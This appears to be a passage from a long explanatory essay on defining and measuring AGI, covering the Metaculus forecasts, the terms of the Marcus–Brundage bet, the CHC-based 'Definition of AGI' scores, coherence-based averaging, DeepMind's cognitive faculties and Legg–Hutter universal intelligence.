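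GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, according to the same OpenAI report, well above the 600 that the criterion mentions. But the criterion also limits how many SAT papers can be in the training data. A model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen more than ten old papers, and outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish their training data. Read strictly, the limit may now exclude most of the systems that are skilled enough to pass.

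In ***Montezuma's Revenge***, the player guides an explorer through an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and pits. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. An early deep-learning system that mastered many other Atari games scored nothing on this one.

An earlier Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), collected forecasts from 90 people, whose final estimate was June 2019. That was about right for specialised programs. Uber's Go-Explore solved the game in late 2018, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on it in 2020. But these programs needed billions of frames of play, whereas 100 hours at 60 frames per second is only 21.6 million frames.

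A general-purpose model has the opposite problem. It may have been trained on walkthroughs of the whole maze, so it needs far less exploration, but it has to time its jumps correctly from the images on the screen. In 2020, the question of whether a system has "learned" the game if it knew the map before playing hardly arose.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, describes the Metaculus question as "resolved in spirit" and says the Atari criterion is keeping it open. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* anticipated this obstacle and bet on "no" because of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement of a unified system.

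By February 2026, AI had met three of the four criteria, all but the game, according to a tally by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Blockchain News reported. But the tally credited more than one model, which the single-system rule doesn't allow. In September 2026 Joey Krug, a venture investor, ran GPT-6 Astra on the game but doubted that the run met the fine print. The fine print covers the inputs, the controls, the hours and the number of rooms, and the same system must also meet the other criteria.

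So the question has not resolved. Metaculus still listed it as open in the second half of 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters.

### The harder question

In August 2020, Barnett added a companion question without "weakly", *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett 2020). Its Turing test is much tougher. The test lasts two hours, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. The system must also be able to use a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it must average 90 percent and score at least 75 percent in every subject. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems at the first attempt. As in the easier question, one unified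 system has to do all of this.

Errors in MMLU could undermine the requirement of 75 percent in every subject, which seems a sensible guard against gaps in knowledge. Gema and colleagues checked MMLU for mistakes in 2024 and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew virology perfectly could lose marks for disagreeing with a faulty answer key and so fail the whole definition, a problem nobody could have seen from the criteria alone in 2020.

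"Harder" is also imprecise, because the lists overlap but neither contains the other. A system could build the Ferrari and pass the two-hour interrogation without ever having played *Montezuma's Revenge*, which would make it a "general AI system" but not a "weakly general" one.

### A forecast that moved later while the models improved

The median is the date by which the pooled forecast gives the question a 50% chance of resolving. Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) put the median for the weak question at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. At another time the median was 18 October 2025, and both dates have passed.

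After that, the median began to move later. Metaculus showed 7 February 2027 in June 2025, and the median for Anthony's question was 17 October 2027 by October 2025. It reached April 2028 in March 2026 and 23 June 2028 in June 2026, according to Metaculus. The most recent Metaculus figure, 3 September 2027, reverses most of the delay. The March 2026 figure for the harder question comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

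| Date of forecast | Weak question, median | Months away | Harder question, median | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | February 2027 | 20 | | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 | September 2032 | 4 years 5 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | 10 to 13 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

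From October 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast date for weak AGI stayed about two years away. This looks strange, because AI was improving quickly throughout. Had forecasters become more pessimistic?

Most or all of the forecast's move to a later date is probably what we should expect from the passage of time. In June 2025 the forecast gave a 25 percent chance of resolution by 20 November 2025, 50 percent by 7 February 2027, and 75 percent by 4 December 2029. Someone who held exactly that view, and then learned only that the question was still open on 20 November 2025, would have to drop the first quarter of the forecast. Half of the remaining 75 points is 37.5, so the new median falls where the old forecast reached 62.5 percent, halfway between its median and its upper quartile. Drawing a straight line between those two dates gives July 2028.

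The actual median never got quite that late. The straight line is crude, and the site's pooling method has quirks, so the close match with June 2028 is partly luck. Still, the delay can be explained without forecasters losing faith in AI. Waiting until June 2026 without a resolution should have pushed the median later than it went, which suggests that forecasters saw the models' abilities as some reason to expect an earlier date.

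Those early dates may have passed without a resolution because the fine print excludes systems that meet the criteria in spirit. Another possible explanation is that nobody ran the test. The question is about when a system will have been "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and an AI company has little to gain from entering a contest that no longer exists or recording 100 hours of a 1980s platform game. If so, the median is partly a forecast of when somebody will run the test. Krug's run supports both explanations, since it took an interested outsider to try the game, and the fine print was still an obstacle.

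A different explanation is that forecasters think benchmarks are a poor guide to general intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades. This is relevant to questions about human-level AI in general, but it hardly applies to the weak question, which only requires passing four tests.

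In the latest move, the median date for the weak question became almost ten months earlier and the median for the harder question more than two years earlier. Forecasters must have changed their minds, because the passage of time alone cannot make a median earlier. The figures don't show whether a particular model prompted the change. The gap between the two medians narrowed from more than five years to about three. Most of the remaining gap presumably reflects the harder question's robot task and two-hour interrogation, since MMLU and APPS are the sort of written test on which language models have improved fastest.

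A third Metaculus question, on how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, has a median of 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the harder "general AI system". Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so this doesn't mean that any one person's views are contradictory. But as a crowd, Metaculus users seem to expect superintelligence to come before a machine that satisfies a definition of plain AGI, perhaps partly because that definition requires the machine to assemble a model Ferrari.

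### The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Marcus and Brundage covering ten tasks. If AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has promised to donate his stake in any case, so the bet only decides who picks the charity. At these odds, Brundage needs to be about 91 percent confident of winning (ten chances in eleven) for the bet to be worth taking on the money alone. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

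Several of the bet's terms address problems with the Metaculus question. The judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, and a system should not fail merely because nobody tried the task. The bettors suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide to "modest". Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but the bettors allow some tailoring because people don't write great screenplays without having seen a film. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the panel of judges, who can consult anyone and take months.

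A panel can use its discretion to pass a run that misses a technicality, which Metaculus's written criteria make difficult. But nobody can work out the panel's verdict in advance, and two reasonable panels might disagree.

The bettors left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage follows robotics less closely. The remaining tasks set different standards. By the bettors' account, ordinary adults can do four of them, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans.

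| Task | Standard | What the judges must assess |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Mostly fact |
| Follow a new novel, including what it only implies | Ordinary adult | Mostly fact, some interpretation |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented claims | Ordinary adult | Fact and taste |
| Master almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Fact |
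| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Fact and taste |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert | Fact |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books | Most proficient humans | Taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Most proficient humans | Taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Most proficient humans | Fact, and a view of its importance |
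| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient humans | Fact |

There are only six ordinary and expert tasks, so Brundage can't win unless AI also completes at least two of the tasks at the limit of human ability. For each ordinary or expert task that AI fails, it must complete one more task at that limit.

Suppose Brundage gives AI a 95 percent chance on each ordinary and expert task and 90 percent on converting proofs. If the tasks are independent, he needs about a 75 percent chance on each of the other three (the books, the screenplays and the discoveries) to reach the 91 percent chance of winning that the odds require. The tasks are surely not independent, since a breakthrough in writing would help with several, but the calculation gives an idea of how demanding the bet was for Brundage.

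Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A reader commenting on the original announcement made much the same point and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. The objection is fair if the list is a definition of AGI, because almost no one has written a Pulitzer-caliber book, let alone made a Nobel-caliber discovery as well.

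The bettors agreed only that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, which makes the list a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. If Brundage wins, a sceptic will find it hard to deny that the AI is general, but Marcus could win because no machine had written a great novel, even if AGI had arrived. It is therefore a mistake to cite the bet as a test that AI has "failed".

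Even the standards for ordinary adults are uneven. A later amendment requires obituaries as long and as good as those in the *New York Times*, where professionals write them. A participant in gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* asked how much education the "ordinary adult" tasks require, and suspected that most people would find them harder than Marcus expects.

### The ten tasks in late 2026

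In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), posted on 3 September, Marcus called the new model impressive and hoped to see whether it could make progress on the ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. He labelled the post very tentative, and he is a party to the bet, so it gives one side's view at the time, not a ruling on the bet.

The strongest challenge to that verdict has come from games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the most relevant result, because the bet requires *new* games and the ARC-AGI-3 environments are unfamiliar by design. Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,000, far below the bettors' limit. In a post that Marcus reproduced, ARC Prize wrote that the model surpassed human performance on 96 percent of the levels. But these environments are small puzzle worlds, and a judge might want games closer to those people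 buy and play.

On commercial and hobbyist games the record is mixed. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) describes how the language model Astra won NetHack, a notoriously unforgiving dungeon game, on 21 September. In January, Kenny had been convinced that a language model would need a carefully handcrafted harness to win. Astra instead built its own, without Kenny writing any code, and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny considers NetHack a useful test because a model can explain what to do and then fail to do it. The result is weaker evidence for the bet because Astra played with reference material open, including the game's source code. NetHack is also decades old, so it is very unlikely that the game was new to the model.

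The same goes for *Portal*, a 2007 puzzle game. Astra finished it without help in about 24 hours, for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had beaten *Pokémon Red*, a children's game, but *hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that it took about 112,000 steps.

GPT-6 Astra did worse at Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour run in which it got further than any other AI system before a Creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up. The model then turned to growing potatoes.

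A strict judge would say these results fall short of "almost any new video game within a few minutes or hours", since the famous games aren't new and Minecraft took days and ended in defeat. A lenient judge could cite ARC-AGI-3 as evidence on new games, NetHack as evidence on difficult ones, and the bettors' instruction to judge feasibility. This task looks close to being met, and Marcus's "none" is weaker here than it was when he wrote it, 18 days before the NetHack win.

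The film and novel tasks are easier to run. The judges need works that came out after the model's training ended, a good set of questions, and someone to check the answers for made-up details. But neither task has a pass mark. The novel task includes the word "reliably", but the bettors didn't specify how many novels that means or how many mistakes an ordinary reader may make.

A similar gap affects legal briefs. Since 2023, lawyers have gotten into trouble for filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot made up. Those incidents come from careless use and are poor evidence of what the best system could do with a million dollars of computing and a database in which to look up every citation. Checking that the cases exist is routine, but the panel has to judge whether a brief is "cogent" and "persuasive".

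Recent achievements in coding are impressive but differ somewhat from the bet's task. The 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues list began from a working program, so the AI had an exact specification for the new version. The bet requires code written from a plain-language description, possibly one given by someone who can't program. The code also has to be bug-free, and testing can't prove that a 10,000-line program has no bugs. Few professional programmers would promise that, and if the judges take "bug-free" literally, most experts couldn't do the task.

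Converting proofs is the opposite case, because a proof checker can judge the result without dispute. After discussion with the mathematician Daniel Litt and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who first framed the task, the bettors made it easier. The AI has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the proofs should rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or close to what those libraries contain. But it has to get all 20 right, and a system that succeeds on 97 percent of such papers would do that only 54 percent of the time.

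Another, subtler risk is that the formal statement may not match what the paper claimed. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to check the match. Even so, of the tasks at the human limit, this is the one an AI is most likely to accomplish, because it can keep trying until the checker accepts its work. Marcus expected the new model to do best in "verifiable domains".

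That would leave Brundage needing one more task, if AI manages every ordinary and expert one. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a candidate for the scientific discovery task. The proof can be correct whether or not anyone likes it, but it is harder to say whether it is "paradigm-shifting". It answers a question that mathematicians had already posed, while the phrase suggests a result that changes which questions people ask. The judges of the bet will have months to assess its importance, whereas real Nobel committees often wait decades.

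Judging the books and screenplays is almost entirely a matter of taste. "Caliber" means that a machine need not win the prize, but it also means that no prize jury's decision will settle whether the work is good enough. Readers who know that a machine wrote a book may mark it down, and readers who don't know can't take into account the requirement of little or no human involvement. The panel could have outside critics read machine and human work blind, and then check separately how much help the machine had, though the terms don't require this. If AI does well on the ordinary and expert tasks and converts the proofs, and the judges decide that no discovery was paradigm-shifting, the bet will depend on whether they think a machine has written a good enough book or screenplay.

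## The case for scoring human cognitive abilities

If the judges of the bet decide that no AI has written a Pulitzer-caliber book, their verdict won't show what the AIs lacked. An AI might have lost track of the plot, misjudged how people feel, or written dull prose. Supporters of ability-based definitions want to find what is missing, so they test the abilities people use for almost everything, such as memory and reasoning, instead of setting feats.

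Scoring human cognitive abilities also offers an answer to the complaint that whoever chooses the tasks decides the result. Psychologists developed their lists of abilities to test people, mostly before language models existed, so nobody chose the categories to make chatbots look good or bad.

### Where the list of abilities comes from

Scoring human cognitive abilities usually starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for many test scores.

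Suppose a thousand people take six tests: two of vocabulary, two of logic puzzles, and two of crossing out letters against the clock. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on the other, and the same goes for the two puzzle tests and the two speed tests. Scores on different kinds of test agree less closely. Factor analysis can then explain most of the pattern with three factors, which a psychologist might name knowledge, reasoning and speed. (The mathematics finds the factors, but people name them.)

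The three factors usually correlate too, because people who are good at one kind of test tend to be somewhat better at the others. Repeating the analysis on these factors yields a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*. CHC theory therefore has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's synthesis, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises, has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

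*A Definition of AGI* calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. By the 2000s, almost all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it, openly or implicitly. (The paper also refers readers to published criticism of the theory.)

### Ten domains at ten points each

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including McGrew and Gary Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They compare the AI with one person rather than with the combined knowledge of all educated people. But a score of 100 percent represents an unusual person who has mastered every domain, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

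Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the ten domains from CHC's broad abilities. They left out physical abilities and senses such as smell and touch because they wanted to measure only the mind. Each domain is worth ten points, and the AGI score is the total.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
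| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules from examples, adapting to new rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly hallucinations |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, among others |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds, voice |
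| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

An earlier version gave GPT-5 a total of 58, which some later work still uses.

Each domain is divided into smaller items, whose pass marks come from very different sources. For full marks in science, a system needs the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology). For finding rules from examples, it takes Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern, once in words and once in pictures. Each version earns no points for a result below the 50th percentile of human scores, one point from the 50th, and two from the 90th.

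Adaptation is worth one point and uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The system has to infer a sorting rule from feedback, then abandon it when the rule changes without warning. Four points for avoiding hallucinations depend on one threshold. When a system answers factual questions without looking anything up, it must make up answers less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-5 did so more than 30 percent of the time, according to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. (Adam Khoja is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors.)

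### The missing memory

Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. To test it, an examiner tells the system something, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or the user's preference for the Oxford comma. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, the examiner opens a new session and checks what the system has retained. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze these models after training, so the models can't learn anything lasting from use.

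Users get around this by putting everything relevant into the model's context, the text it can use while it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and object that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. For the same reason, they don't count web search as memory, and the memory tests forbid external tools.

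A LessWrong essay, *a bad definition of agi*, replies that the zero is unsurprising when tools are banned. It also argues that even if some AGIs would score 100 percent, not all would, because a system can use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. That seems right, since people with poor memories keep diaries and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A score of 100 percent is therefore more plausible as a sufficient condition for AGI than as a necessary one.

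The complaint about tools is weaker, because the rule doesn't exclude memory itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. A product that writes notes to itself and reads them in the next session is harder to classify. Examiners could disagree about whether the notes are a tool or part of the system, and up to ten points would depend on the answer.

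### Scores since GPT-5

The project page for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published figures. So the 57 percent figure is more than a year old and is weak evidence of how current systems would score.

Scores on some items would surely change. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the adaptation item, on which GPT-5 scored zero, to ARC-AGI-3, the game-like test on which GPT-6 Astra later did well. (ARC Prize explains that even the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.) But adaptation is worth only one point. And because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would not raise the score. A score capped at human level can't measure superhuman ability, so AI could transform mathematical research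 while its AGI score stayed the same.

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott sorted the missing abilities by the kind of advance each needed, and expected ordinary engineering to deal with nearly all of them. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, against a human average of 88.9 percent. Only long-term memory seemed to need a breakthrough, perhaps about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

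### What an average hides

Very different systems can have the same total score. A system that scores 0.57 in all ten domains has the same average as one that scores 1.0 in five and 0.14 in the other five, but the first is mediocre in every domain, while the second has mastered half of them and can do little in the rest.

The two should not count as equally general, argues Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for instance, needs working memory. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the generalized mean. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

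Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

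Fourati does not pick one value of p. The coherence score averages Mₚ over all values from −1 to 1, which amounts to taking the area under the curve and dividing by the width of the interval:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp

For the uneven profile in the example, the geometric mean is √(1.0 × 0.14) ≈ 0.37, and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/1.0 + 1/0.14) ≈ 0.25.

| Measure | 0.57 in all ten domains | 1.0 in five, 0.14 in five |
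|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Coherence score | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Using the earlier total of 58, Fourati gets a coherence score of 24 percent for GPT-5, and 7 percent for GPT-4.

These figures are less reliable than they look because they depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati raises every zero to a floor of one millionth. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36 percent instead of 24. Fourati describes the floor as the lowest detectable ability, but the tests can't detect anything like a millionth. Most items are worth at least a tenth of a domain, so a zero only means that the system earned no points.

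Most of the drop from 58 to 24 comes from one domain, memory storage. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that matches GPT-5 except for scoring 30 percent in that domain. Its ordinary average is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score works out at about 55 percent, more than double GPT-5's. Whether this sensitivity to one domain is a flaw depends on how badly missing memory cripples a system, and the formula already includes an assumption about that.

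Fourati cites results on other benchmarks as some support for these scores. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is close to the 6 percent it scored on another hard benchmark. But these percentages measure different things on different scales, so the matches are weak evidence.

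Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded that a system could score 90 percent with no memory storage and still be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

If the definition requires 100 percent, the choice of mean does not affect which systems count as AGI, because each of these means reaches 100 percent only when all ten scores do. It only affects how far from AGI a system appears to be. If the pass mark were lowered to 90 percent, for example, the choice would also affect which systems count, because a system can have an ordinary average of 90 percent while scoring zero in one domain.

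### Whether human abilities fit machines

Factor analysis relies on differences between people's scores, so an ability that all healthy adults had equally would produce no factor, however much depended on it. Davis raised the same problem about human exams. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address the problem by adding questions few people would bother to ask an adult, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry" or what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

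A machine may have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. For example, people who do well on tests of on-the-spot reasoning usually do well on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not be true of AI. Since they therefore don't know which abilities matter most in a machine, they weight them all equally.

But equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how abilities are divided into domains. The list of broad abilities in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts long-term memory once and knowledge twice (general and specialised). *A Definition of AGI* does the reverse. If it had used the other list, and GPT-5 had scored 9 out of 10 on both kinds of knowledge, the same results would have given GPT-5 a total of 64 percent instead of 57.

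Other choices would change the total much more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with none could not score above 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is one of many reasonable ones.

One alternative is to run a factor analysis on machines' test scores to see which of their abilities correlate. But the data are thin compared with those for humans, because psychologists can give the same tests to thousands of unrelated people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) has scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with many gaps, because early models came out before the newer tests existed and developers no longer report results on the older ones. Only 19 models have scores on all five of its core benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic made 21 of the 39 models, and successive models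 from one company are hardly independent subjects.

Some evidence suggests that the ten domains don't separate cleanly in machines. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when given the puzzles as text instead of images. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models much worse at them. In both cases the models seem to have had trouble seeing the puzzle rather than reasoning about it. Poor vision therefore lowers a model's scores for reasoning and working memory, which includes remembering images, as well as for visual processing.

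These are doubts about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The speed domain is especially open to them. In one of its items, the system must draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The score may depend more on the software connecting the model to the mouse than on anything people would call intelligence.

### A task list under the headings

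Each domain is a list of tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* says it specifies "a large collection of well-scoped tasks". Most of the headings come from CHC theory, but people chose the items and their weights rather than drawing the items at random from a declared pool. Finding rules from examples is worth four points and planning only one. In auditory processing, four of GPT-5's six points come from speech recognition. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's score in that domain would fall from 60 to 33 percent if the domain's five parts counted equally.

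Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they specify tasks rather than fixed sets of questions. Doing well on a particular dataset is usually necessary for credit but not enough, and examiners should also check whether a system can still answer reworded questions. Anyone can grade a system and publish an estimate, and readers can decide whether the grading was reasonable. This flexibility reduces the agreement between examiners that made task lists attractive.

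The headings are still useful because they make gaps harder to overlook. None of the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet requires a system to remember last week's conversation, so a system with no lasting memory might pass. Someone writing tasks from the list of CHC abilities would be very unlikely to omit lasting memory.

However, they didn't prompt a decision about autonomy. Aguilera Briones rates the approach highly because it builds on a century of test construction and has a precisely defined comparator, but points out that it leaves open whether performance on request is enough.

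### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Ryan Burnell, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026. The paper draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and it also lists ten abilities, but not the same ten. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

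The differences between the two lists suggest that human cognition can be divided in more than one way. Three of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* are types of memory. The Google DeepMind list counts memory as one of its ten faculties and includes attention and metacognition, which *A Definition of AGI* doesn't treat as separate domains. The Google DeepMind team leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and proposes measuring it separately across all the faculties.

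It also has no total score, which avoids the dispute about averages. For each faculty, examiners report the share of adults in the comparison sample that the system outperforms. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". This understates the standard, because few people are above the median in everything. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one person in eleven would be.

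The team takes nearly the opposite position on tools from Hendrycks and colleagues. It would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may not be separable. The team admits that this makes some results harder to interpret, since a system that looks up the date of a battle is demonstrating search rather than memory.

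*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is mainly a plan for tests, and it illustrates its profiles with three hypothetical systems rather than scoring real ones. The team considers existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many good ones are public and models may have trained on them. Existing benchmarks also leave large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the paper, it launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build the missing tests. The gap in learning is especially awkward because some researchers think learning is what a definition of intelligence should measure.

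## The case for defining intelligence as the ability to learn

A system can do well on a test because it learns quickly or because somebody prepared it for that test. People who define intelligence as the ability to learn want a measure that distinguishes these two cases. They care less about how well a system performs than about how much help and practice it needed to reach that level.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) describes a simple program that stores a good move for every game situation it has met. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one in storage. With unlimited examples, this program could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise. Developers can therefore raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise, either by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, for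 example, trained on 45,000 years' worth of *Dota 2* and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

This is also Chollet's answer to the common complaint that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would work on many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because the general ability belonged to its programmers. On this view, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of learning new skills across a wide range of tasks.

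### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter tried to turn learning ability into a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

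- π is the agent, which could be a person, a fly or a program.
- E is the set of environments. It contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including random behaviour, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. The rewards represent the goal.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
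- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

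The agent has to work out which environment it is in by observing it and seeing which actions bring rewards, so it can't get a high total without learning. Deep Blue earns a large reward in chess, a fairly complex environment, but very little elsewhere, so its universal intelligence is very low.

Nobody can compute the number exactly, because nobody can compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and there is no general way to tell which will eventually stop and produce the right output. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter descriptions without ever proving that any of them is the shortest.

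Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test.

Even if K were computable, the length of the shortest program would still depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Two examiners who chose different languages might rank the same two agents differently.

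*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for their formula. Chollet objects to their aim of one absolute scale for every possible agent. He thinks a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a specified range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we can currently assess.

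### Skill-acquisition efficiency

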